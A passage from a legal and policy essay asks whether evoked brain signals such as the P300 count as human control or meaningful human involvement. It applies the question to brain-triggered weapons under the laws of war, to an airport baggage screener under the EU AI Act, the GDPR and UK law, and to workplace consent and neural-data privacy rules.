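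| Context control: supervision | Watch an attack and abort it | No |

Mode B fails on the last row because the gun has already fired by the time the soldier becomes aware of a target. Koecke concludes that the soldier can't predictably keep the attacks lawful and therefore lacks meaningful human control, so the weapon violates both distinction and proportionality.

Some of the "yes" answers are generous. A soldier under orders to keep the system running may not feel free to disconnect it. People also can't observe their own P300, so they would need a great deal of feedback to learn when their brain responses go wrong.

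Another possible objection is that a soldier can't veto a rifle shot after pulling the trigger, even if they then realise that the man was shooting at a wolf. But that soldier could have held fire before pulling the trigger, so the law can blame them for not looking properly. With Mode B, the soldier's only chance to look properly and hold fire was when they chose to switch the system on.

### A gun that waits for an answer

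Engineers could remove this problem by letting the brain response aim the gun but making it wait for a deliberate command before it fires.

Noll predicted in 2014 that a review thorough enough to let states apply the law would destroy the speed advantage that weapons triggered by brain signals are supposed to offer. That is largely true of the shot itself, but the preparation for it could still be faster. Suppose the decoder detects a response half a second after a target appears, the gun takes 1.5 seconds to turn, and the soldier needs 0.8 seconds to recognise the target and press a button. If the press starts the gun turning, it can fire after 2.3 seconds. If the brain response starts it turning, it is ready after two seconds. The soldier can look at the target for those two seconds before pressing the button, and the shot still comes 0.3 seconds sooner.

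The US directive already allows such a design. A semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets to an operator and rank the selected ones, as long as the operator controls the decision to select each target. The brain response would then point out a possible target, like a box that software draws around a vehicle on a screen.

A hold after which the weapon fires unless the soldier objects is more doubtful. It would restore the veto that Koecke requires, so it might pass the on-the-loop standard. But Koecke values the veto because it gives the soldier a last chance to check whether the man is an attacker or has just shot a wolf. A standard based on that reason should require the soldier to have made the check, and a soldier who doesn't object may not have made it. Requiring a deliberate command to fire is safer for a weapon aimed at people.

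### Whether a brain response could do better

Koecke's rejection of testing depends on the premise that a brain response can never follow the targeting rules better than the same person's conscious choice. The article doesn't cite an experiment to support this. The premise is a claim about how people perform, so it could turn out to be false.

Soldiers make mistakes in conscious decisions. Ramos (2026) uses a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment, but the title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, is a reminder that this judgment can fail badly. Exhaustion and fear might distort a considered decision more than they distort the recognition of a familiar shape. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a study of simulated drone teams, provides some evidence, though not clear evidence, that brain scores can be more accurate than people's stated answers when an AI has misled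 them.

Two-way brain interfaces, which send information into the brain as well as reading it out, could also change the comparison. Gielas cites Noam Lubell and Katya Al-Khateeb for the view that these interfaces can integrate human and AI capacities, and adds that this might help protect civilians by giving soldiers a better picture of the battlefield. It would also make a soldier's response less independent, because if an AI sends its assessment into the soldier's brain before reading the response, the response may partly repeat that assessment.

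The premise is plausible for some tasks and unproven for others. A brain response might be better at detecting a rifle in a cluttered picture, but it is much less likely to be better at establishing why a man is holding the rifle, since that often takes more than one image and more than half a second. Distinction and proportionality usually depend on questions like why he is holding it, so Koecke's conclusion can hold even if "impossible" is too strong.

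The premise also leaves out the decoder, comparing only the soldier's two ways of deciding. A Mode A decoder can mistake ordinary brain activity for an imagined button press. If it checks for a command twice a second and is wrong once in a thousand checks, it will fire without a command about seven times an hour. A physical trigger hardly ever does that. Koecke finds that Mode A raises no problems of legality because the soldier decides consciously, but a conscious decision is useful only if the gun doesn't fire without one. A proper review of Mode A would need the decoder's error rates, and the weapon would probably need a separate safety switch that the soldier operates by hand.

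Koecke accepts that someone could argue that a fully autonomous weapon might outperform people and take better precautions. The same argument isn't available for Mode B, because the soldier could always decide consciously instead. A government could therefore face a stricter rule for a gun that uses a soldier's brain response than for one that uses no soldier. This is consistent if the aim is to compare each weapon with the best feasible alternative, but it would be strange if the aim is to keep people involved, because it gives armies a reason to remove the soldier.

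### Control before the last moment

Regan (2026) argues that we should look for human control throughout the targeting process, not only at the end. Much of that process happens long before a shot, when commanders decide which area to attack and when, what counts as a target, how much civilian harm they would accept and which weapons to use. The US directive similarly spreads human judgment across stages. It covers design, testing and training, and requires weapons to stay within limits of time and place that fit the commander's intentions.

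Existing weapons support this view. A homing missile may find its target after launch, when nobody can call it back. The directive still counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in ways that maximize the chance that they find only targets an operator has selected. So a weapon can't be unlawful just because nobody can veto its strike in the last second.

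But someone has selected the missile's target, whereas in Mode B nobody decides to attack this particular man. Commanders choose the area, and the soldier chooses to switch the system on. The directive excludes a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, from its term "specific target group", and a decision to shoot "armed men in this valley" would be at least as general. Control can come before the last moment, but in Mode B nobody ever makes the decision that the law requires.

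Context can sometimes remove that problem. Suppose Mode B is used on a warship, where it can fire only at incoming drones and no civilian aircraft are nearby. The commander has settled the question of distinction in advance, because everything the gun can shoot at is a lawful target. Article 36 allows for such cases, since it covers use that is unlawful in "some or all" circumstances, and a review can approve a weapon with restrictions. Koecke's finding applies to an armed ground vehicle that shoots at people, so it doesn't mean that every weapon fired by a brain response would be unlawful. On the warship, however, automatic defences would probably make the brain response unnecessary.

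Koecke acknowledges a related objection, that precautions may belong to the rules on particular attacks and not to the review of a weapon. A state could then develop and buy Mode B lawfully but would have to take constant care whenever it used it. Koecke cites scholars who want to keep proportionality out of weapons reviews because it depends so heavily on context, including William Boothby, a weapons lawyer who has written a book on brain technologies in warfare. If they are right, Koecke has shown only that using Mode B among civilians would be unlawful, which falls short of a ban on the weapon. Koecke prefers the stricter reading partly because it is more cautious.

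### Rules that states could adopt

Gielas argues against banning all military brain-computer interfaces, since a ban could slow research that helps people with paralysis and other conditions. Passive interfaces might help soldiers follow the law. A system that detected mental overload could pass a decision to a less stressed colleague, so a person would still make the judgment. The decoders would have to work much better than workload monitors have in tests on later recordings or new people.

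A narrower ban has a precedent in the 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which outlaws lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers. States adopted it before blinding lasers had come into wide use. Gielas suggests that states could similarly prohibit certain high-risk interfaces, such as implants, or forbid interfaces from controlling weapons directly. Boards could also certify systems that demonstrably reduce harm to civilians, and governments could make military funding depend on rigorous trials.

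A ban on implants would not solve the main problem, because Mode B would be just as unlawful if the signals came from a cap. A ban on direct control would prevent Mode B but also forbid Mode A, which could be the only way for a soldier with paralysed hands to operate a weapon deliberately. Koecke's distinction suggests a more precise rule: no weapon may fire at a person on an evoked brain response unless someone has separately and deliberately chosen that person as the target. The rule would still allow a brain response to turn a camera, wake a colleague or start a gun turning.

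If no party to the convention objects, states could adopt such wording in the accord they have agreed to discuss until 2028. They could also apply it now in their own weapons reviews, which need no one else's consent.

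## Civil rules on human oversight and automated decisions

Outside war, most rules on human oversight protect the people affected by automated decisions. Suppose a screener at a European airport wears an EEG cap while X-ray images of bags go past at three a second. Her brain response to one suitcase pushes the decoder's score over the threshold, and a guard searches the suitcase and its owner. The traveller complains that no human decided on the search. The airport replies that a trained screener's brain picked out the bag.

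Much depends on what happened between the score and the search. Perhaps a gate diverted the bag and the guard searched whatever arrived. Perhaps a colleague glanced at the flagged image for three seconds while a queue was building and the manager disliked refusals. Or the colleague may have studied the image, questioned the traveller and been free to let the bag go.

The EU and UK rules on oversight do not mention brain signals, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a brain signal counts as human involvement. Any answer is therefore an interpretation of rules written with other machines in mind.

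### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as some kinds of policing, border control and recruitment. Annex I lists existing product safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies that want to build in human oversight have no such standard to follow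 yet, though there are national guides, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it changes the design significantly. Engineers usually train a P300 decoder afresh for each viewer. That probably counts as routine calibration rather than a new design, but the regulation doesn't address this.

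The Act's article on human oversight may never apply directly to airports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's law on civil aviation security in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products that Section B covers, and the article on human oversight isn't one of them. Instead, under the European Commission's *Article 102*, the EU must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules for airport security equipment. If the brain-reading scanner counts as security equipment, the traveller probably can't rely on the oversight article directly. A similar headset used by police or customs officers might fall under Annex III, but the entries there mostly concern assessing or identifying people, and a system that looks for guns in bags isn't clearly on the list.

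The 2026 amendments also moved machinery into Section B. A factory robot that stops when it detects an error-related potential will therefore get its oversight rules from machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is a useful test even where it doesn't bind an airport, because it lists five specific things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

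Overseers must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. The screener could learn the decoder's error rates during her own training. But she can't monitor the decoder while she watches three bags a second, because she finds out which bags it flagged only when the stream ends.

Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. The screener can't rely too much on an output she hasn't seen, so this requirement matters mainly for the colleague who receives the flags. A brain signal might help by alerting that colleague when their attention has lapsed, although workload monitors have often done badly in realistic tests.

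The colleague must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 means that the screener's brain activity resembled her responses to known targets. A reviewer who misreads it as an 80% chance of a gun will order far too many searches.

The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the output. An evoked response falls short most clearly here. People can override an output only once it exists, but the P300 comes earlier, because the decoder uses it to produce the output.

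Finally, overseers must be able to halt the system with a stop button "or a similar procedure". A deliberate brain command might well qualify, and for a paralysed operator it could be the only stop available. An error-related potential is less likely to qualify. In the robot-arm experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the decoders caught 70% of errors. A robot that relied on them to stop would carry on through the other 30%, so they could be a useful addition to a stop button but a poor replacement for one.

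The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The screener may have the competence and training. Her employer could also give her authority to release bags, but she doesn't exercise that authority by producing a P300.

Another paragraph of Article 26 fits the signal better. It requires deployers who control a system's input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The screener's EEG goes into the decoder, so on the most natural reading it is input data. The airport would then have to check whether the decoder works on her, since it doesn't work on everyone.

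Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to review each output. An airport could appoint a supervisor who watches the error rates, sends bags back from the side belt and can stop the whole system. The search might then satisfy Article 14 even if nobody had looked at the traveller's bag before the guard opened it. But the supervisor would be providing the oversight, and the airport couldn't also count the screener's brain response as oversight.

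### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

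Someone might try to satisfy the rule by having two officers wear EEG caps. Both would study a suspect's photograph and then watch a stream of faces that the software had proposed as matches. If each officer's decoder wrongly flagged 5% of the non-matching faces and the errors were independent, both decoders would flag only one non-matching face in 400. That would be a useful filter, but the errors would probably be related because both officers had studied the same photograph.

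Even if the two officers' mistakes were unrelated, their brain responses probably wouldn't meet the rule. To verify a match, an officer has to compare the faces and be able to conclude that they differ. To confirm it, the officer has to accept the result, but the P300 occurs whether or not the officer would accept it. The two officers could look at the remaining faces again and decide whether they match, and those decisions would satisfy the rule.

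### Brain-made labels are a matter of data quality

Labelling training images falls under different rules. The European Commission's *Article 10* lists annotation and labelling as data preparation, alongside cleaning and updating. It doesn't require a person to have judged each example, so a developer can lawfully use a label derived from brain signals without showing that it was anyone's considered view.

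The labels must still meet the standard for training data in high-risk systems, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. In the annotation experiment by Parekh and colleagues, 38 of the 200 targets (19%) were left without a label. That hardly matters for a collection of panda pictures, but if the targets were guns in luggage, the training data would mark 19% of them as harmless.

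The most useful clause for brain-made labels requires developers to have practices for stating their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". For a P300 label, the statement should say that the picture drew a response like those to known targets. A developer who wrote that the label meant "dangerous bag" would be stating the wrong assumption. InnerEye's soft labels need the same care, because a middling score doesn't always reflect doubt.

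Article 10 also requires developers to look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. InnerEye's training method has such a feedback loop, because the vision model's uncertainty determines which pictures the viewer sees next. A bias in the early labels could therefore affect which pictures get labelled later.

The article applies less clearly to a robot that learns from live error signals, because it refers to data sets and doesn't mention rewards. A stored record of the signals is arguably a training data set, but a reward that the software uses once and discards fits the wording less well.

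Meeting the rules on data doesn't remove the need for oversight. If a company trains a luggage scanner on labels derived from viewers' brain signals, someone still has to be able to oversee the finished scanner. The viewers may have left years earlier, and they never saw the bags it now flags.

### Whether anyone took part in the decision

The traveller has a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, quotes the article in full. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that the EU's directive on police data also has a rule on such decisions,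 which would matter if police carried out the search.

The search has to be serious enough for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to apply. The GDPR's examples of serious decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Opening a suitcase for two minutes is probably not as serious as these, while a body search or a missed flight comes much closer. The system also has to process the traveller's personal data, which it does if the airport links the image of the bag to a passenger.

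If the guard searched every bag that the gate diverted, the main dispute is over the word "solely". EU guidelines, which the Dutch consultation quotes, define solely automated decisions as those made "by technological means without human involvement". The airport can argue that this decision was not solely automated, because there would have been no flag without the screener.

The same guidelines make that argument difficult. They require any oversight of the decision to be meaningful, and organisations can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the guidelines' requirement that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. The screener didn't know there was a decision, so she couldn't change it.

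The screener is in a similar position to a bank clerk who types a customer's income into a computer that then refuses the loan. The clerk is human, and the refusal couldn't have happened without the clerk, but nobody would call it the clerk's decision. The comparison isn't perfect, since the clerk only copies a number while the screener's brain has recognised something in the picture. Still, her brain recognised a resemblance to a gun, and she had no say in whether that was a reason to search someone.

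Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The airport would probably need a law that authorises the automated decision itself, and a general power to search passengers may not be enough.

Article 22 also puts extra limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health. If the screener's EEG counts as health data, then a decision about the traveller is based on sensitive data about someone else. One exception requires explicit consent from "the data subject", the person the data are about, who would be the screener. The text doesn't rule out the odd result that her consent would make it easier to search the traveller.

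### When the score is the decision

The airport may instead argue that the guard made the decision. The credit agency SCHUFA tried a similar defence in the case that the EU court decided in December 2023. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the details and their weighting secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

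The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know it.

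A guard who searches every diverted bag draws on the decoder's score as strongly as anyone could. The ruling matters most if an outside company runs the decoder and sends only flags to the airport. That company might then be making the decisions itself, and the traveller could ask it for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company could tell him what the screener was looking for, where the threshold was and how often flags turn out to be wrong, which would help him more than a list of electrode weights.

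SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour from data about that person, whereas the decoder rates a response to a bag. A court could confine the ruling to scores about people for that reason. The concern about the gap would still apply, because the traveller needs an explanation that the guard does not have.

### What a reviewer has to do

Having a colleague review the flag before the search helps only if the colleague can affect the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' own use of personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of the report's examples, in which advisers had formal authority to override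 a system's classifications. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often kept them from using it.

The colleague who has three seconds for a review and an impatient manager is in much the same position. No EU text sets a minimum time for a review, so a court would have to look at how the review worked in practice.

The share of flags that the reviewer rejects would be good evidence. In the earlier example of an hour's viewing, the decoder flagged 2,106 images, of which only 324 showed a target. A reviewer who approved 95% of the flags would order about 2,000 searches, and at least 1,676 of them would find nothing. Some of those bags would deserve a search, because harmless things can look like guns. But a reviewer who was really looking would surely have rejected far more than 5% of the flags.

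That evidence becomes less useful as the decoder improves. If 99 flags in 100 were right, a careful reviewer would also agree with nearly all of them, so the SCHUFA judgment's phrase "in almost all cases" could describe either a careful reviewer or a careless one. An airport could show the difference by planting false flags and recording how often reviewers caught them.

The colleague who studies the image and can refuse is in a much stronger position. Under the guidance that AEPD repeats, a decision based on an automated recommendation can count as not solely automated. However, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. At the airport these might be the cord of a hair dryer, the traveller's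 explanation or a police officer's permit for a gun.

Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be a different person. The screener could take off the cap, look at the image again and decide for herself.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

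The phrase "in the taking of the decision" excludes people who only designed the system, such as the engineer who chose the threshold. The airport has a slightly better argument about the screener, because her response occurs while the system is processing that traveller's bag. But if any human contribution were enough, the word "meaningful" would add nothing. The better reading is probably that she had to be able to influence the decision knowingly, though no court has yet said so.

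*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, sets a matching test for police and other law enforcement bodies. It covers decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, so a score based only on the bag may not count, but one that also used the traveller's past journeys would.

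The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is revising its guidance. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* uses the statutory definition. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Automated decision making* that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", covering any "conclusion or outcome" of a certain kind. A flag might then itself be a decision. The ICO published the draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final version later that year, with a statutory code of practice to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

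A finding that no human was meaningfully involved in a decision has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* explains that the ICO thinks the law has moved from a ban with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. People can get information about the decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, which again raises the question about the screener's EEG.

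A right of challenge works quite well for a refused loan, because the bank can look again and lend the money. It works badly for a suitcase search, because by the time a person reviews the traveller's complaint, the guard has already searched the suitcase and the plane may have left.

The table gives the most likely answers for the traveller, assuming the search is serious enough for the GDPR and the UK test to apply. No court has tested these answers.

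| What happened after the flag | AI Act, Article 14, where it applies | GDPR, Article 22 | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard searched every diverted bag | Possibly met, if someone else could monitor, override and stop the system | Solely automated | No meaningful involvement |
| A colleague had three seconds and was under pressure to agree | Doubtful, because the power to override existed mostly on paper | Probably solely automated | Probably no meaningful involvement |
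| A colleague studied the image and could refuse | Probably met | Not solely automated | Meaningful involvement |

The first row looks inconsistent only because Article 14 is about whether people can control the system, while Article 22 is about whether a person took part in this decision. Article 22 also does nothing about guns the decoder misses, since a traveller whose bag goes through unsearched has no complaint. The other passengers might have one, and Article 14 would cover their safety too.

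### Decisions about the screener

The screener may have a claim too. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of someone's "performance at work" and "reliability". If the headset classified her as inattentive and the software automatically cut her shift and her pay, Article 22 could protect her as it could a loan applicant. The monitor in the earlier example would give 29 warnings every hundred minutes, 21 of them false, so she would have good reason to insist that a person review the decision. Her claim would be separate from the AI Act's limits on reading workers' emotions.

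### Intent to sign

Electronic signature law already deals with machines that convey a person's decision. In the United States, the ESIGN Act of 2000 accepts almost any form of signature, including a sound, symbol or process, if the person "executed or adopted" it "with the intent to sign the record". The EU's eIDAS regulation similarly defines an electronic signature as data that the signatory uses to sign.

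A brain signal could meet these definitions. A paralysed woman who spells out her name with a P300 speller, at the bottom of a contract she has read, is using a process with the intent to sign. But if a company shows her the contract for a third of a second and its decoder detects a favourable response, she hasn't signed it, even if the decoder is right about her response. She might have liked the price and still wanted to ask her lawyer about one of the clauses.

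The rule works because it doesn't depend on the technology. The same P300 can be a signature in one setting and have no legal effect in another, depending on what the person was using it to do. The oversight rules could take the same approach and count a signal as a person's involvement only if the person knowingly used it to approve or reject a particular output. The traveller would then win against the airport that relied on the P300 alone, and nobody would need to settle whether the screener's brain activity amounted to a decision.

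Intent would not be enough for oversight, though. The law usually holds people to contracts they signed without reading, because they are mainly risking their own money. The colleague who approves the search in three seconds fully intends to approve it, but the traveller is the one who gets searched. A rule based on intent would still need the existing requirements that the person overseeing the decision be competent, have authority and look at the relevant facts.

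## Consent, mental privacy and responsibility

The airport screener signs a consent form before her first shift with the headset. If a traveller later complains that no human decided to search him, the airport could use the form to argue that she had agreed to let her brain responses count as her decisions.

A form like this can cover several things. Consent to recording lets the airport measure her brain activity. Consent to a use lets it use the measurements for a purpose such as flagging bags or training a vision model. She can give both kinds of consent without accepting a particular conclusion drawn from the recording, for instance that she recognised a gun in a grey suitcase or that her attention lapsed at 10:14.

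The screener's consent form doesn't settle whether she thought the hair dryer was a gun. Similarly, a woman who gives an interview can agree to recording and publication, then object that the published paraphrase isn't what she meant. The journalist can't answer her by pointing to the signed release, because it doesn't establish what she meant.

A reviewer whose brain signals flag images could decide in advance to treat every flag as her own, which may be enough if a flag only puts an image on a review list. But a 20-minute session at three images a second produces 3,600 scores, and she can't know beforehand what any of them will be. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, makes a related point about devices that both read and stimulate soldiers' brains. A soldier can agree to use such a device without understanding how it influences him from moment to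 moment.

A Chilean case shows that people can consent to having their brain activity recorded without consenting to a particular use of the recordings. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from Emotiv, accepted the company's terms and later sued. Emotiv had kept his recordings, and argued that it used such data for research only in anonymised form. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them, because anonymising the data did not replace his specific consent to research. The case did not involve a disputed conclusion about what Girardi thought, so the court did not have to consider whether he would have had to accept one.

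### Pressure to agree

The most widely adopted standard on consent is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which the organization's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. Under its provisions on work, employers should deploy neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker must actively opt in and be able to opt out at any time. Unlike a treaty, the recommendation does not bind states.

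A headset can be hard to refuse even when wearing it is officially voluntary. ICTS Europe promises screening at five times the current rate. If that were true, a manager's statistics would show a screener who declined the headset working at a fifth of the rate of colleagues who wore one. That difference could pressure her to wear it even if nobody threatened her.

In November 2026, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a report on brain interfaces meant to enhance healthy people. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), the report warns that people in schools, workplaces and defence depend on those who might want them to wear a device. It recommends judging each use separately, partly by whether people can genuinely refuse. The report doesn't name any employer or military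 unit that uses interfaces for enhancement, so its concern about pressure to wear them is mostly a forecast. But Nexithon Technologies points out that organisations are already trialling fatigue monitors in aviation and mining, where the same pressure could arise.

Soldiers are even less free to refuse. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the US military discharged or court-martialled some service members who refused the anthrax vaccine. A commander could probably defend an order to wear a brain-recording cap more easily than an order to be vaccinated, because the cap is less intrusive than an injection and comes off at the end of a shift.

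If a company has used a screener's brain responses to label training images, the vision model will still reflect those responses after she opts out. The company can delete her recordings, but it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

### Withholding an involuntary response

The screener can withhold all her responses by taking off the cap, closing her eyes or no longer looking for guns. Withholding a single response is much harder, because she would have to recognise the object before she knew which response to suppress.

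People can disguise a response, though. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a P300 test for guilty knowledge, in which a detail that only the culprit would recognise should produce a larger wave than irrelevant details. The test identified 82% of "guilty" volunteers, but only 18% of those who had learned to respond secretly to the irrelevant details, for example by wiggling a toe inside a shoe. The secret responses made the irrelevant details meaningful too, which hid the difference. A screener could spoil a whole session this way, but she couldn't use it to take back a single flag.

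According to Inside BCI (2026), police in India have used brain-wave tests since the 2000s to look for signs that a suspect experienced a crime. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take such a test breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. People may still take the test voluntarily, but courts cannot admit the results as evidence on their own.

The court's reason for that last rule also applies to the screener. The judges held that even people who agree to the test have no conscious control over their responses during it, so their consent didn't make the results their own statement. However, courts may admit something that police discover by following up a voluntary test. If a brain response leads investigators to a buried knife, for example, the knife can be used as evidence. An airport could likewise treat a flag as a reason to look in the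 bag.

### Rules on collecting brain data

Newer laws mostly treat brain signals as sensitive information. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, while Connecticut's covers only the central, but both include EEG. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. Its privacy law also excludes people acting as employees, so it would do little to protect a screener at work. The proposed federal MIND Act, which three senators announced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules.

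From 1 January 2027, a new California law will bar employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), has no exception for workers who consent. It defines a surveillance tool as almost any device that collects data about employees without a person directly observing them. The screener's headset would probably qualify, even if the airport used it only to find guns.

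An airport would surely argue that finding guns is a matter of safety. One clause of the law lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" the tools fall outside the ban. Nexithon Technologies reads this as an exception for safety, but Barnes & Thornburg reads it as allowing safety tools only if they don't do what the law forbids. The drafting history favours Barnes & Thornburg's reading. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) indicate that one draft clearly exempted tools used to ensure safety, and that legislators later removed the exemption. They also removed a provision that would have let employees sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

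The law exempts the development of some aircraft and defence products where a federal law or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary. In California, a contractor might therefore be able to test a brain-triggered gun on its own staff, even though an airport couldn't monitor a screener with a headset.

One motive for the ban was doubt about whether the technology works. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes the practices that draft targeted, including the collection of neural data, as "scientifically questionable". This doubt would weaken if decoders improved, but the worry about invasiveness would remain and might grow.

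### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban very likely covers inferring emotions from EEG. Under the Act, an emotion recognition system works from biometric data, which can come from the technical processing of someone's physiological characteristics, and brain activity is physiological.

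It is harder to decide which brain signals are about emotions. The Act's preamble lists surprise and satisfaction as examples but excludes physical states such as fatigue, so the ban doesn't cover a tiredness monitor for pilots. It probably doesn't cover a P300 score for guns either, because recognising an object isn't an emotion. It would cover the decoder that estimated whether people were satisfied with AI-generated images if an employer used it on staff without a medical or safety reason.

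Error-related potentials are difficult to classify. Engineers use them to detect a robot's mistakes, but they may largely reflect the viewer's surprise. A factory could accurately say that it measures the robot's performance through the worker, and the worker could just as accurately say that it measures her surprise. If the signal stops a robot arm before it hits someone, the safety exception would probably settle the matter. The exception would help the factory much less if it only wanted to train the arm to pack boxes faster.

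### Brain recordings as evidence

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general issued a report on neurotechnology in justice systems. According to Inside BCI, its non-binding recommendations call for states to prohibit compulsory or coercive uses, including software said to read intentions or memories. Under the recommendations, any use would require informed consent that people can revoke, and judges would examine that consent with particular care because courts and prisons are coercive. Courts would also require independent scientific review before admitting evidence from neurotechnology.

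Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) relays the report's warning that recordings from a gaming or wellness headset, not only from police equipment, could end up in court. A prosecutor would be at least as tempted to use a screener's recordings if a gun had got through on her shift. The University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law* notes, however, that Canadian courts have considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive.

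### The question these rules leave open

An airport could follow all the privacy rules and still mislead the traveller. Suppose the screener freely opts in, the airport encrypts her recordings and deletes them every night, and nobody uses them to judge her mood or her work. The airport could still tell the traveller that a human decided to search him, even though these protections don't establish whether her P300 was a decision.

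The newer instruments mostly govern who may collect brain data, what they may infer from it and who else may see it. None appears to set a test for when a signal counts as someone's decision. A typical concern is that of a UN Human Rights Council resolution, which warns of tools that can "access, monitor and manipulate" a person's neural system. The airport had the screener's permission to access her brain activity and hasn't manipulated her, but it has overstated what she did.

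In September 2026 a group that advises the European Commission on ethics argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim, and that governments should look at the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, call for new fundamental rights to protect the mind. They also warn that vivid brain images can give an illusion of objectivity, and a decoder's score of 0.8 could easily do the same.

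Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed the neural data law on 30 September 2026, along with SB 947, a law on automated dismissals. Under SB 947, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone needs a human to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. The laws do not connect the restrictions on brain signals with the requirement for human judgment. An employer could try to present a manager's brain response to a list of names as that judgment, although it would be a poor way to corroborate the decision.

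### When a brain response is an act

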